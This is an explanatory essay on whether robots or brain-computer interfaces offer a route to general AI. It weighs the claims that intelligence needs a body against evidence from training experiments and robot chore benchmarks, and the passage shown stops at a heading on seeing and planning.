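# Robotics and Brain-Computer Interfaces as Routes to General AI, and the Research Problems in Their Way

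## What would it mean to reach general AI through robots or brain interfaces?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks; some definitions add physical tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Most attempts to build AGI have relied on software models that learn from text, images and code and act, if at all, through a computer. Some researchers instead expect AGI to come through robots, which learn by sensing and acting in the physical world, or through direct links between human brains and computers.

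By late 2026, AI was far more advanced in software and mathematics than in physical work. AI systems wrote professional code and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (October 2026) reports that most AI systems that act in the physical world were still limited to a specified set of tasks, settings and machines.

### What people mean by the robot route

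Embodiment means having a body with sensors, such as cameras, and actuators, such as motors, through which a system perceives and changes its surroundings. Much of the difficulty is in manipulation, which includes grasping, inserting, folding and assembling objects and using tools. A general-purpose robot also needs transfer, the ability to succeed with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were not in its training data.

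Many roboticists now start from a robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then used for many robot tasks, with or without further training. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the effects of an action. Training examples often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. They can also come from simulation, but skills learned there tend to work less well on a physical robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap.

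People who say that AGI will come through robots may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

- **The necessity claim:** no system can become generally intelligent without a body.
- **The speed claim:** AGI is possible without a body, but work on robots will get there sooner.
- **The definition claim:** physical skill is part of what "general" means, so a system that cannot act in the physical world is not AGI, however well it reasons.

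Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs a body. Wang and Sun (2025) overstate the agreement in *Toward Embodied AGI* when they say embodied AI is widely recognized as either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition. In *Position*, which proposes a scale of AGI levels, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) describe the need for a body as a matter of debate and find that most definitions cover only non-physical tasks.

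A single AGI without a body would refute the necessity claim. Morris and colleagues leave open a milder form of the claim, that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. Such a system would need the body while learning but could later run in a data centre. The speed claim is about timing, so fast progress in software counts against it even if robots also improve. No experiment can settle the definition claim, because it is about how a word is used. Even if the definition of AGI includes physical skill, engineers could finish the reasoning in software and add the body last, in which case robots would have played no part in developing the reasoning.

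Suppose a robot learns to fold laundry in homes it has never seen. Under the definition claim, this is progress towards AGI. It is weak evidence for the necessity claim, because it doesn't show what a system without a body could do. It supports the speed claim only if learning to fold also made the system better at other tasks, or taught its builders how to make a system that is better at them.

### What people mean by the interface route

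The term "human-computer interface" covers screens, keyboards, speech and the working methods that people build around them. The most direct kind is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, divides reading into three stages: the device acquires a signal, processes it and drives an output, and the user then sees the result, which alters the next signal. A program called the decoder translates the recorded brain signals into words, cursor movements or other output. Engineers compare interfaces by information rate, measured in bits per second. Most medical work aims to restore lost abilities, while augmentation means raising a healthy person's abilities.

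Brain-computer interfaces existed before Jacques Vidal introduced the term in the 1970s. Between 1969 and 1971, Eberhard Fetz and collaborators showed that monkeys could learn to move a meter needle with a single neuron to earn food, according to *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope*.

The hope of thinking better by joining people to computers is older still, and at first it did not involve implants. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" and that the partnership would think as no human brain had. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and putting other people's data into comparable form. He admitted that this sample of one was inadequate.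 He thought the weak point was input and output, since most available computers offered nothing more immediate than an electric typewriter. He proposed a surface on which person and machine could both draw, large shared displays, and a speech recognizer with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) observed that people affect the world only through "limited motor channels", yet solve problems far too complex for those channels to handle directly. They do this with artifacts, language, methods and training, and Engelbart proposed redesigning all of these together with the person as one system. A BCI addresses the limit he named by bypassing the muscles, but it changes only one artifact, and the language, methods and training still have to be adapted to it. For a healthy user, its benefit is whatever it adds to a good screen and keyboard, which Engelbart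 did not yet have.

Three claims about interfaces need the same separation.

- **The partnership claim:** a person joined to a computer is itself the advanced intelligence.
- **The acceleration claim:** better-equipped researchers will build AI sooner.
- **The brain-data claim:** recordings from brains can make AI systems more capable, as training data or as a guide to design.

Licklider is the obvious early source for the partnership claim, but he did not present symbiosis as the final stage. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together in the meantime. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do militarily significant thinking alone by 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

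The partnership claim is also hard to state. If the standard for AGI is an ordinary adult, any adult with a laptop already meets it. The claim is interesting only under a higher standard, such as a person joined to a machine who outperforms every unaided person, and even then someone must decide how much of the result is artificial. Burnell and colleagues face a related problem when they test AI systems together with their tools. They compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

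The acceleration claim goes back to what Engelbart called the "regenerative feature" of his plan. He wanted to augment computer programmers first, partly because his own laboratory needed programs. Programmers with better tools would be more effective at building the next tools. Under this claim, the AGI itself may be ordinary software that is not connected to a person. The interface affects only when the AGI arrives, so the claim depends on how much of a researcher's time the interface saves.

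The brain-data claim does not depend on augmenting the user. A volunteer could wear or carry a recording device for a limited period, and a model built from the recordings could then run without being connected to a brain. An interface too slow to help a healthy user might therefore still yield useful data.

### How the definition decides what is in the way

A subproblem is a separate technical problem that a route to general AI would have to solve. The bottleneck is the subproblem that currently limits overall progress, regardless of progress on the others. Which subproblem is the bottleneck depends on what counts as general AI, and definitions differ most sharply over whether it includes physical skill.

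*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

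The ten abilities exclude motor skills and touch because the aim was to measure a mind and not its sensors or actuators. The psychological theory behind them, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, does include such physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Their tests still include some questions about physical understanding that an AI system can answer without moving anything. One asks which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, and another type asks whether a video is physically plausible.

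If physical skill were added as an eleventh ability with equal weight, and GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would fall from 57 to about 52 per cent. A system with full marks on the original ten abilities and no physical skill would get 91 per cent, and reaching 100 would require solving robotics. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading too much into such totals, since a system with 90 per cent and no long-term memory would be badly impaired.

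With the ten abilities as they stand, robotics can be the bottleneck only if the necessity claim is true. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged visual processing and continual learning to be the hardest gaps in GPT-5's profile, and thought only continual learning needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, a forecast that is not about robots. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

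Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. Their levels of AGI rate systems by performance and generality, and a "Competent AGI" must reach at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They also discuss OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording could include robotics, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021.

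The newer DeepMind framework is less clear about whether general AI needs a body. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, and under "generation", the production of outputs, they include motor control of a body or robotic actuators alongside text, speech and computer control. They mention touch but do not develop it, and they allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The framework does not specify how evaluators should combine scores within a faculty, so it is unclear how much lacking a body would count against a system.

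Wang and Sun define embodied AGI as embodied AI that interacts as people do and performs diverse, open-ended real-world tasks with human-level proficiency. They divide progress towards it into five levels, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot can do | Driving comparison |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping, with some tolerance for new surroundings | Speed control |
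| L2 | Sequences of simple actions drawn from a fixed set of skills | Parking |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, adjusting as conditions change, but unreliable on entirely new ones | Long highway drives under human monitoring |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has never met | Most driving, with little human intervention |
| L5 | All-purpose daily help, with human-like social understanding | All driving, with no human intervention |

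In 2025 Wang and Sun placed existing robots between L1 and L2. The bottlenecks on this scale included transferring from one kind of task to another and reacting while the surroundings change. The second hardly matters to a program proving a theorem. But the scale does overlap with the cognitive definitions. Wang and Sun want robots that accumulate skills and update what they know after training, which is close to the continual learning on which GPT-5 scored zero. Solving that subproblem would help under either definition.

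The coffee test checks the physical requirement with a single errand. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account of a workshop at the University of Tennessee, turns his remark into a test with rules. The robot starts at the door of a typical home, whose owner has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of AI. It must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

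Part of the argument for the test is that engineers would have little reason to attempt it except to build a machine that can learn any similar chore. They could hand-code most of the skills, but if they only wanted coffee, they would do better to build a coffeemaker into the robot. The workshop participant who proposed the test guessed that a ten-year-old could pass it in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice.

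The test gives too much weight to physical skill to work as a definition of AGI, since it would fail a system that solves open problems in mathematics but cannot open a jar. Morris and colleagues discuss a similar test from Gary Marcus, which requires an AGI to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. They note that, unlike most definitions, it requires a robot. Marcus proposed it alongside four other tasks, including understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, but Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be enough.

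## Does general intelligence need a body?

Authors who say that AGI needs a body seldom set out the whole argument. Pieced together from several of them, it has five premises.

1. A word means something to a system only if the system can connect it to the world through senses of its own.
2. General intelligence requires knowledge of the physical world that text leaves out.
3. Abstract reasoning rests on perception and movement, so engineers must build those first.
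4. A system can learn what causes what only by acting and seeing the result.
5. Only a body can supply the senses, the missing knowledge and the opportunity to act.

The argument concludes that general intelligence needs a body, which follows only if the last premise and at least one of the others are true. For instance, a system might need to see the world, but a camera without a body might be enough for that.

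### Do words need senses behind them?

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Cryptologists can decipher ancient scripts because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language from such a dictionary, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind could not get meaning from symbols alone either.

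His proposed solution has three layers. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and they let a system compare how alike two things are. Categorical representations keep only the features that separate members of a category from everything else, so the system can tell a horse from a donkey. The third layer attaches names to these categories, which the system can combine to describe things it has never encountered. Someone who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "A zebra is a horse with stripes."

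All of this requires sensors, but not arms or legs. A model trained on labelled photographs already has something like the first two layers. Harnad was also criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he proposed neural networks as a natural way to learn the categories. Today's language models are neural networks, though one trained only on text still resembles the dictionary reader.

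Whether a language model understands words is a separate question from what it can do with them. Harnad began from John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules so well that his replies pass for a native speaker's. Searle assumed perfect performance and argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, so the thought experiment sets no limit on performance, which is the basis of most definitions of AGI. Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary does imply a limit, because that person never learns to use the language. Language models passed that limit when they learned from text to translate, summarize and answer questions.

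Lacking senses does affect language models' concepts. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared the concepts of people and language models. The models did well on emotion and on how easily a word calls up a mental picture, but their sensorimotor knowledge was poor. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 models, asking them to list the properties of concepts. It found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts, although two of the models had internal features related to grounding. These experiments measure how closely a model resembles people, and a model could associate "justice" with quite different things than a person does and still reason well about a legal case.

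### What text leaves out

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a sentence is only one interpretation of a scene. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests mess, but messiness is a matter of degree and taste, and a complete description of the room would never end. An explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of that shade. Even an abstract plan must fit physical facts, such as the height of a ceiling or the load a floor can bear.

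In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) uses apples to make a similar argument. A person who has handled many apples knows roughly how their stems curve and how the bitterness of an unripe one compares with that of other fruit, but would struggle to write this down. Cyc, a project to encode common sense in formal logic, distinguished 14 kinds of "in", and Goertzel thought none of them quite captured the word.

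Goertzel nevertheless concluded that a body is "valuable but not necessary". People could in principle supply all this knowledge in words, but he called it foolish to attempt an AGI with no body at all, because teaching it through conversation alone would be painfully slow. The program also couldn't simply read, because it would need common sense to understand the ordinary text it was supposed to learn common sense from. His solution was to write the common sense down in simple English. Language models later avoided the problem by learning to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text, which considerably weakens his practical argument for a body.

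Goertzel preferred a "post-embodied" mind, which has a body but also knowledge that did not come through it. One of his examples was a person with a brain chip connected to the internet.

### How much does a four-year-old see?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared how much data a child gets through sight with how much a language model gets from text. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds. He put the flow through the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes a second, for a total of roughly 10^15 bytes. A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has taken in about 50 times as much data.

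LeCun now makes a more modest comparison. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports him saying in July 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has seen about the same amount. The child's total matches 16,000 hours at roughly 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of the rate LeCun used earlier. On these figures, the child no longer has a 50-fold advantage.

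The amount of data a child takes in through vision depends on what one counts. Some estimates put the optic nerve's capacity at about 10 megabits a second, which would give a total of 7 × 10^13 bytes, close to LeCun's new figure. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes repeat earlier ones. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but replies that it is also dense with information about how the world works. Text is compressible too, and his comparison doesn't measure the useful content of either. By one estimate, people act on only about 10 bits a second, and counting only those bits would reduce the child's total to about 70 megabytes.

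The comparison also leaves out how little language a child needs. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears at most 105 million words in four years, generously assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The model in LeCun's example read about 100,000 times as much. Children clearly learn more from each word, but the byte counts can't show whether this is because of vision, inherited brain structure or a better way of learning.

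People born blind receive almost none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes, yet they learn to speak and reason. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a young blind child had her own sensible meaning for the word "look". When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces. Many people severely paralyzed from infancy, for example by spinal muscular atrophy, also develop normal intelligence, though they have never crawled or handled objects freely. So even a human mind can develop without sight or without skilled movement. But these people still hear, feel and influence what others do for them, and there is no comparable evidence about a person with no senses and no means of acting.

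LeCun's figures are a reason to train AI on more than text, but they give no particular reason to build a body. His argument is about learning by watching, and a camera can collect video without a robot. His company, AMI, is building world models that learn from video. Tan and Jaiswal themselves observe that his work on world models hardly mentions embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI.

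### Brooks's robots and Moravec's paradox

In the mid-1980s, most robots that planned their actions first built an internal model of their surroundings, then searched it for a plan, then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this was the wrong place to start. In 1986 he introduced the subsumption architecture, which had no central model. Instead, it had layers of control that each linked sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards places worth exploring. Higher layers could override lower ones, and the lower ones kept working if the higher ones failed. By 1991 Brooks had built walking robots that moved like insects, and he argued that a robot had little need for an internal model because it could sense the world directly.

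According to Goertzel, Brooks planned to start with simple robots capable of simple cognition and gradually make both more complex. The first steps worked, but the robots never progressed from insect-like behaviour to abstract reasoning. Language models acquired that reasoning from text, and roboticists then put the models into robots. This is nearly the reverse of the order predicted by the argument that general intelligence needs a body. *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review that presents embodiment as a foundation for AGI, traces the field back to Brooks but lists large language models among the technologies that made it practical.

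Moravec's paradox explains part of Brooks's difficulty. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult standards on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which refined sensing and movement over hundreds of millions of years but produced abstract thought only recently. Tan and Jaiswal make the same point with GPT-4, which passed the US bar exam, while billions of people who could not pass it find food and shelter every day. LeCun was still making this point in July 2026, when he said that no machine could do what a house cat does.

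Moravec's paradox is good evidence that physical skill is hard to engineer. It does not show that reasoning depends on physical skill, as is sometimes claimed. If machines can reason well but move badly, then reasoning evidently doesn't require skilled movement first.

### Does learning about causes require acting?

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, say that language models pick up correlations within sequences, whereas an agent that acts on its environment can grasp what causes what. Part of this argument has a sound mathematical basis. Let P(storm | low reading) be the chance of a storm when a barometer reads low, and P(storm | do(low reading)) the chance when someone has forced the needle down. The first is high, but the second is just the ordinary chance of a storm, because moving the needle does not change the weather. Someone with only a record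 of readings and storms could not tell whether the needle causes storms or falling air pressure causes both. Forcing the needle down a few times would show that the needle does not cause storms.

Someone has to intervene to discover causes, but it need not be the learner. Text contains many reports of experiments, repairs and accidents, and students get most of their causal knowledge from them. A software agent can also run its own experiments by changing one line of a program and comparing the results. Neither source helps predict the results of actions that nobody has tried or recorded, such as how a new gripper slips on a wet plate. That gap matters greatly for manipulation and much less for law or chemistry, where records are plentiful.

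Paolo and colleagues also cite an experiment that Held and Hein published in 1963. One kitten controlled the motion of a carousel while a second watched passively, so both had the same visual input. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. The experiment tested how a cat's visual system matures and did not measure reasoning. An artificial system that learns differently may not need to control its own movement.

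### Does it have to be a body?

These papers define embodiment more broadly than most readers would expect. Tan and Jaiswal's definition covers engagement with "a physical or virtual environment". Paolo and colleagues count an intelligent network router as embodied because it senses traffic, adapts to it and changes it. By that standard, a coding agent that runs programs and reads the error messages should also qualify. The claim that general intelligence needs a body is much easier to believe under such a broad definition, but it is no longer a reason to build robots.

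Paolo and colleagues argue more generally that every known form of intelligence has a body. All animals do have bodies, but they also all grow from cells and need food, and few people regard digestion as a requirement for thought. All the examples come from one evolutionary history, so a feature they share may be a result of that history rather than a requirement for all possible minds. To show that intelligence requires a body, defenders of this argument need a mechanism, and for that they must rely on the arguments about grounding, missing knowledge and causation.

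The philosopher Aaron Sloman objected on similar grounds in *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009), and in its subtitle he blamed "the recent over-emphasis on embodiment" for holding up progress. He wrote that it is a tautology that a robot which perceives and acts in the world has a body. He objected to combining this tautology with false premises, such as that intelligence requires a particular type of body, that all cognition is about sensorimotor interaction, or that all cognition takes place in systems closely coupled to sensors and motors. Planning next year's holiday, for example, is cognition that isn't about sensorimotor interaction.

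### Mathematical proofs without bodies

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about who had the idea, and on either account the agents proved a theorem about fluids without physical contact with one.

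*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that in December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal model found a counterexample, so the answer is no.

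Defenders of embodiment reasonably reply that a body should matter least in mathematics. The definitions state everything a proof may use, and a program can check each step without observing the world. Nobody can check in this way whether a shelf will hold a row of books or whether a patient is in pain. The two proofs therefore show that a system can do advanced abstract reasoning without first having perceived and moved, but they provide little evidence about physical common sense.

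A second reply is that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from. This is true and may explain why text was enough. But if a system can inherit the benefits of human bodies through text, it doesn't need a body of its own.

### Does video, game or robot data improve reasoning?

If physical experience improves thinking in general, training on it or its nearest substitutes should raise scores on tests unrelated to the physical world. Several teams ran experiments in 2025 and 2026 that come close to testing this.

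Tong, Fan and colleagues, including LeCun, trained models from scratch in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) so that none could rely on earlier language training. One model learned from 520 billion tokens of text alone, and others learned from the same amount of text plus a similar amount of visual data. Adding raw video hardly changed how well a model predicted text. The model with video did slightly better on web text like its training data and slightly worse on an unfamiliar collection of notes. A model trained on a mixture that added captioned images and recordings of navigation, including robot navigation, did slightly worse than the text-only model. Adding text clearly improved the images that the models generated.

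Their navigation test also suggests that robot data may not have unique value. The task was to predict what a camera would see after a given movement. With training fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off when only 1 per cent of the data came from navigation. The other 99 per cent was general training data, of which ordinary video helped most. However, the models were small, using about 1.5 billion parameters for each token, and predicting text is only a rough stand-in for reasoning.

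In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a finished language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 7 million YouTube clips without captions to predict the next piece of each image. They then gave this model and an untouched copy of the original the same training on images with text. The video-trained model scored 5.1 points higher on average across ten image benchmarks and 2.9 points higher across four video benchmarks. On 14 text benchmarks it averaged 48.9, against 48.0 for the copy.

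That last small difference arose because video reduced the damage that image training did to general reasoning, but it did not lift the model above the 51.4 it had scored before any visual training. On one set of hard reasoning problems, video's advantage was 5.5 points, while repeated runs from the same starting point differed by as much as 11.7. Hwang and colleagues also leave open whether the visual gains come from seeing events unfold or just from seeing more images. The clips contained one frame every five seconds, so a cup could fall and break between two frames.

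Acting in a simulated world comes closer to having a body. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on the Gemini Flash-Lite model. The agent learned from recordings of people playing video games, including their keyboard and mouse actions, and then by reinforcement learning, practising tasks and receiving rewards for success. The researchers compared it with the same Gemini model before this training. The table gives the change in each score as a percentage of the earlier model's score.

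| Test | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* calls these losses minor, and they are small compared with those in some earlier robotics work, where training a model only on actions destroyed its ability to converse. But a 15 per cent loss in mathematics is not trivial, and none of the three scores rose. The team was trying only to preserve Gemini's reasoning, so a different mixture of data might produce better scores.

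General knowledge greatly improved the agents' ability to act in games. The earlier SIMA 1, which learned its language from scratch, could complete only two types of task in a Minecraft test that it had not trained on. SIMA 2, with Gemini's general knowledge, completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. But knowledge from text and images was not enough by itself. Without training on actions, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent.

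The most encouraging result for embodiment comes from much simpler games. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects, with no worked mathematics problems. The model's average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent on three visual mathematics benchmarks and from 44.8 to 57.1 per cent on geometry. Nearly all the gain disappeared when the team rewarded random moves instead of good ones, so the model must have learned something from playing well.

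It is less clear that what the model learned from the game was physical. Xie and colleagues also trained a model on Snake with the board described only in words. Its average score across mathematics, geometry and questions about scenes of blocks rose from 49.1 to 59.6 per cent, compared with 62.3 when the model also saw the board, so about four fifths of the improvement needed no images. The prompts also included hints, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, but most of the gain remained without them.

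Training on puzzles with no spatial setting can have similar effects. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models that practised algorithmic problems in text improved by 29.1 per cent in algebra and 22.3 per cent in geometry. *Stratagem* (2026) trained language models through games against themselves, and found that playing several games instead of one added 6.7 per cent on a mathematics competition. These experiments all involve practice with a clear measure of success, which a robot can provide but text puzzles can provide for far less money.

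### The necessity, speed and definition claims

The claim that general intelligence needs a body is unproven, and the arguments for it are weaker than they were in 1990. Language models learned to use words without senses of their own, and AI systems could do advanced mathematics before robots could do ordinary housework. Where outside experience does seem to help, cameras, recordings and software environments can supply much of it. The best remaining version of the claim is milder, that a system needs a body while it acquires some of its physical common sense. Evidence for this version would be that models' everyday physical reasoning stopped improving with more training video, then improved after practice with robots, but none of the experiments above tested this.

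The evidence against the speed claim is firmer. Language training has helped systems see and act, but training on video and virtual action has so far done little for general reasoning and has sometimes harmed it. Sloman and Goertzel also gave practical reasons to expect slow progress through robots. Sloman wrote that physical robots force researchers to solve too many different problems at once, and Goertzel wrote that work on robot cognition tends to get bogged down in engineering. A shortage of text could make other training data more important. Hwang and colleagues cite a projection that AI developers will have used all public human text within a decade, and an estimate that the world's video holds about 2.6 times as much data as the indexed web. But people filmed most of that video, so a shortage of text would favour world models before robots.

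Tan and Jaiswal argue most convincingly that the definition of general intelligence should include physical skill. They point out that AGI has no accepted test, and predict that most discerning researchers will not be fully convinced a system has achieved it until the system has controlled a robot through long, uncontrolled trials in the real world. They answer the objection that movement belongs to robotics, not intelligence, by arguing that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language. That is a fair argument for their definition, but not for developing physical skill first.

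## Which problems must a general-purpose robot solve, and how far along are they?

A general-purpose robot would do most of the physical jobs that people do, in places that nobody has rearranged for it. Under the definition claim, such a machine is part of AGI, and the speed claim depends on how soon engineers can build one. They must solve at least eleven subproblems: hands, touch, seeing in clutter, planning, context, transfer, reliability, speed, energy, durability and cost.

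*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) begins a similar list with a warning about videos. A company may show the one success in a hundred attempts, arrange the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, or edit the footage so the robot looks faster and steadier than it is. Hardly anyone outside the companies can try the robots themselves, as they could with a chatbot. Long uncut runs, public competitions and paid work are therefore better evidence than edited clips, although the companies themselves supply many of the figures.

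### Hands and touch

A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move) and about 17,000 touch sensors. According to Newman, some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip. But no robot hand yet combines flexibility and sensitivity with human strength and reliability, and the tiny sensors don't survive heavy use. Controlling a hand may be as hard as building one. The software has to find joint positions that will hold an awkward object, plan the motions that tighten a bolt in a narrow space, and react at once when something floppy shifts.

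Factories mostly avoid the problem of dexterity by using simple grippers. The most common is still the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, which Brooks dates to the mid-1960s in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Suction cups are also common, and soft shipping packages have evolved alongside them. Brooks, who built insect-like robots in the 1980s, wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry. His company now makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the makers of humanoids.

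Brooks's main argument is about data. Tesla and Figure, which build humanoids, planned to train them on video of people using their hands. They hoped that a large network would learn dexterity from enough examples, as other networks had learned speech, images and language. Brooks replied that each of those successes began with engineering that prepared the data. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep a compressed voice intelligible. Image systems used convolutional networks, whose design copies parts of the visual cortex and lets them recognize a cat equally well anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text that a separate program has divided into tokens. There were also long-established ways to record sound, pictures and writing, but there is no such way to store a touch and replay it, and video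 leaves touch out.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors, and some nerve endings there detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

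Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn a policy, which maps the current sensor readings directly to the next action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, so a robot might have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed 15 chores that turned out to be a good test of this argument. He grouped them into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and demonstrated them himself. He picked chores he thought would be too hard for robots with simple grippers, cameras and no sense of touch, and expected the hardest to take a year or more to solve.

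The robotics company Physical Intelligence had done most of these tasks by December. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes gold-medal results in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key and cleaning a greasy pan. Its robots earned silver in the other two events, for turning a sock inside out and picking up mock dog waste with a bag. Their hardware kept them from winning gold in those two, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

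The company further trained its robot foundation model, π0.6, on each chore, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. On average, the robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and made 72 per cent progress through a task. A comparison model with no earlier training on robot data never completed a chore and averaged 9 per cent progress.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11 of the 15 chores as completed. In an interview for the article, Holson said he had been surprised to learn that the robots had no force sensors, because he had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require them. Instead, a camera on the wrist films the rubber fingertips and the object as they deform, and the model can infer the forces from the footage. For example, the knife bends and the bread sinks when the robot presses harder.

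These results weaken Brooks's claim that robots cannot learn such chores from cameras alone. They do not show that touch is unnecessary, since the robots failed about half the time and took about five times as long as a person to use a key. Similarly, the woman with numb fingertips became slow and clumsy but still lit the match. Brooks's argument is stronger for tasks where a camera sees little. People can identify an object in the inner pocket of a bag by feel alone, and Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* gives the example of finding one shirt in a gym bag crammed with clothes. None of Holson's gold-medal chores requires searching for something out of sight.

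### Seeing, planning and context

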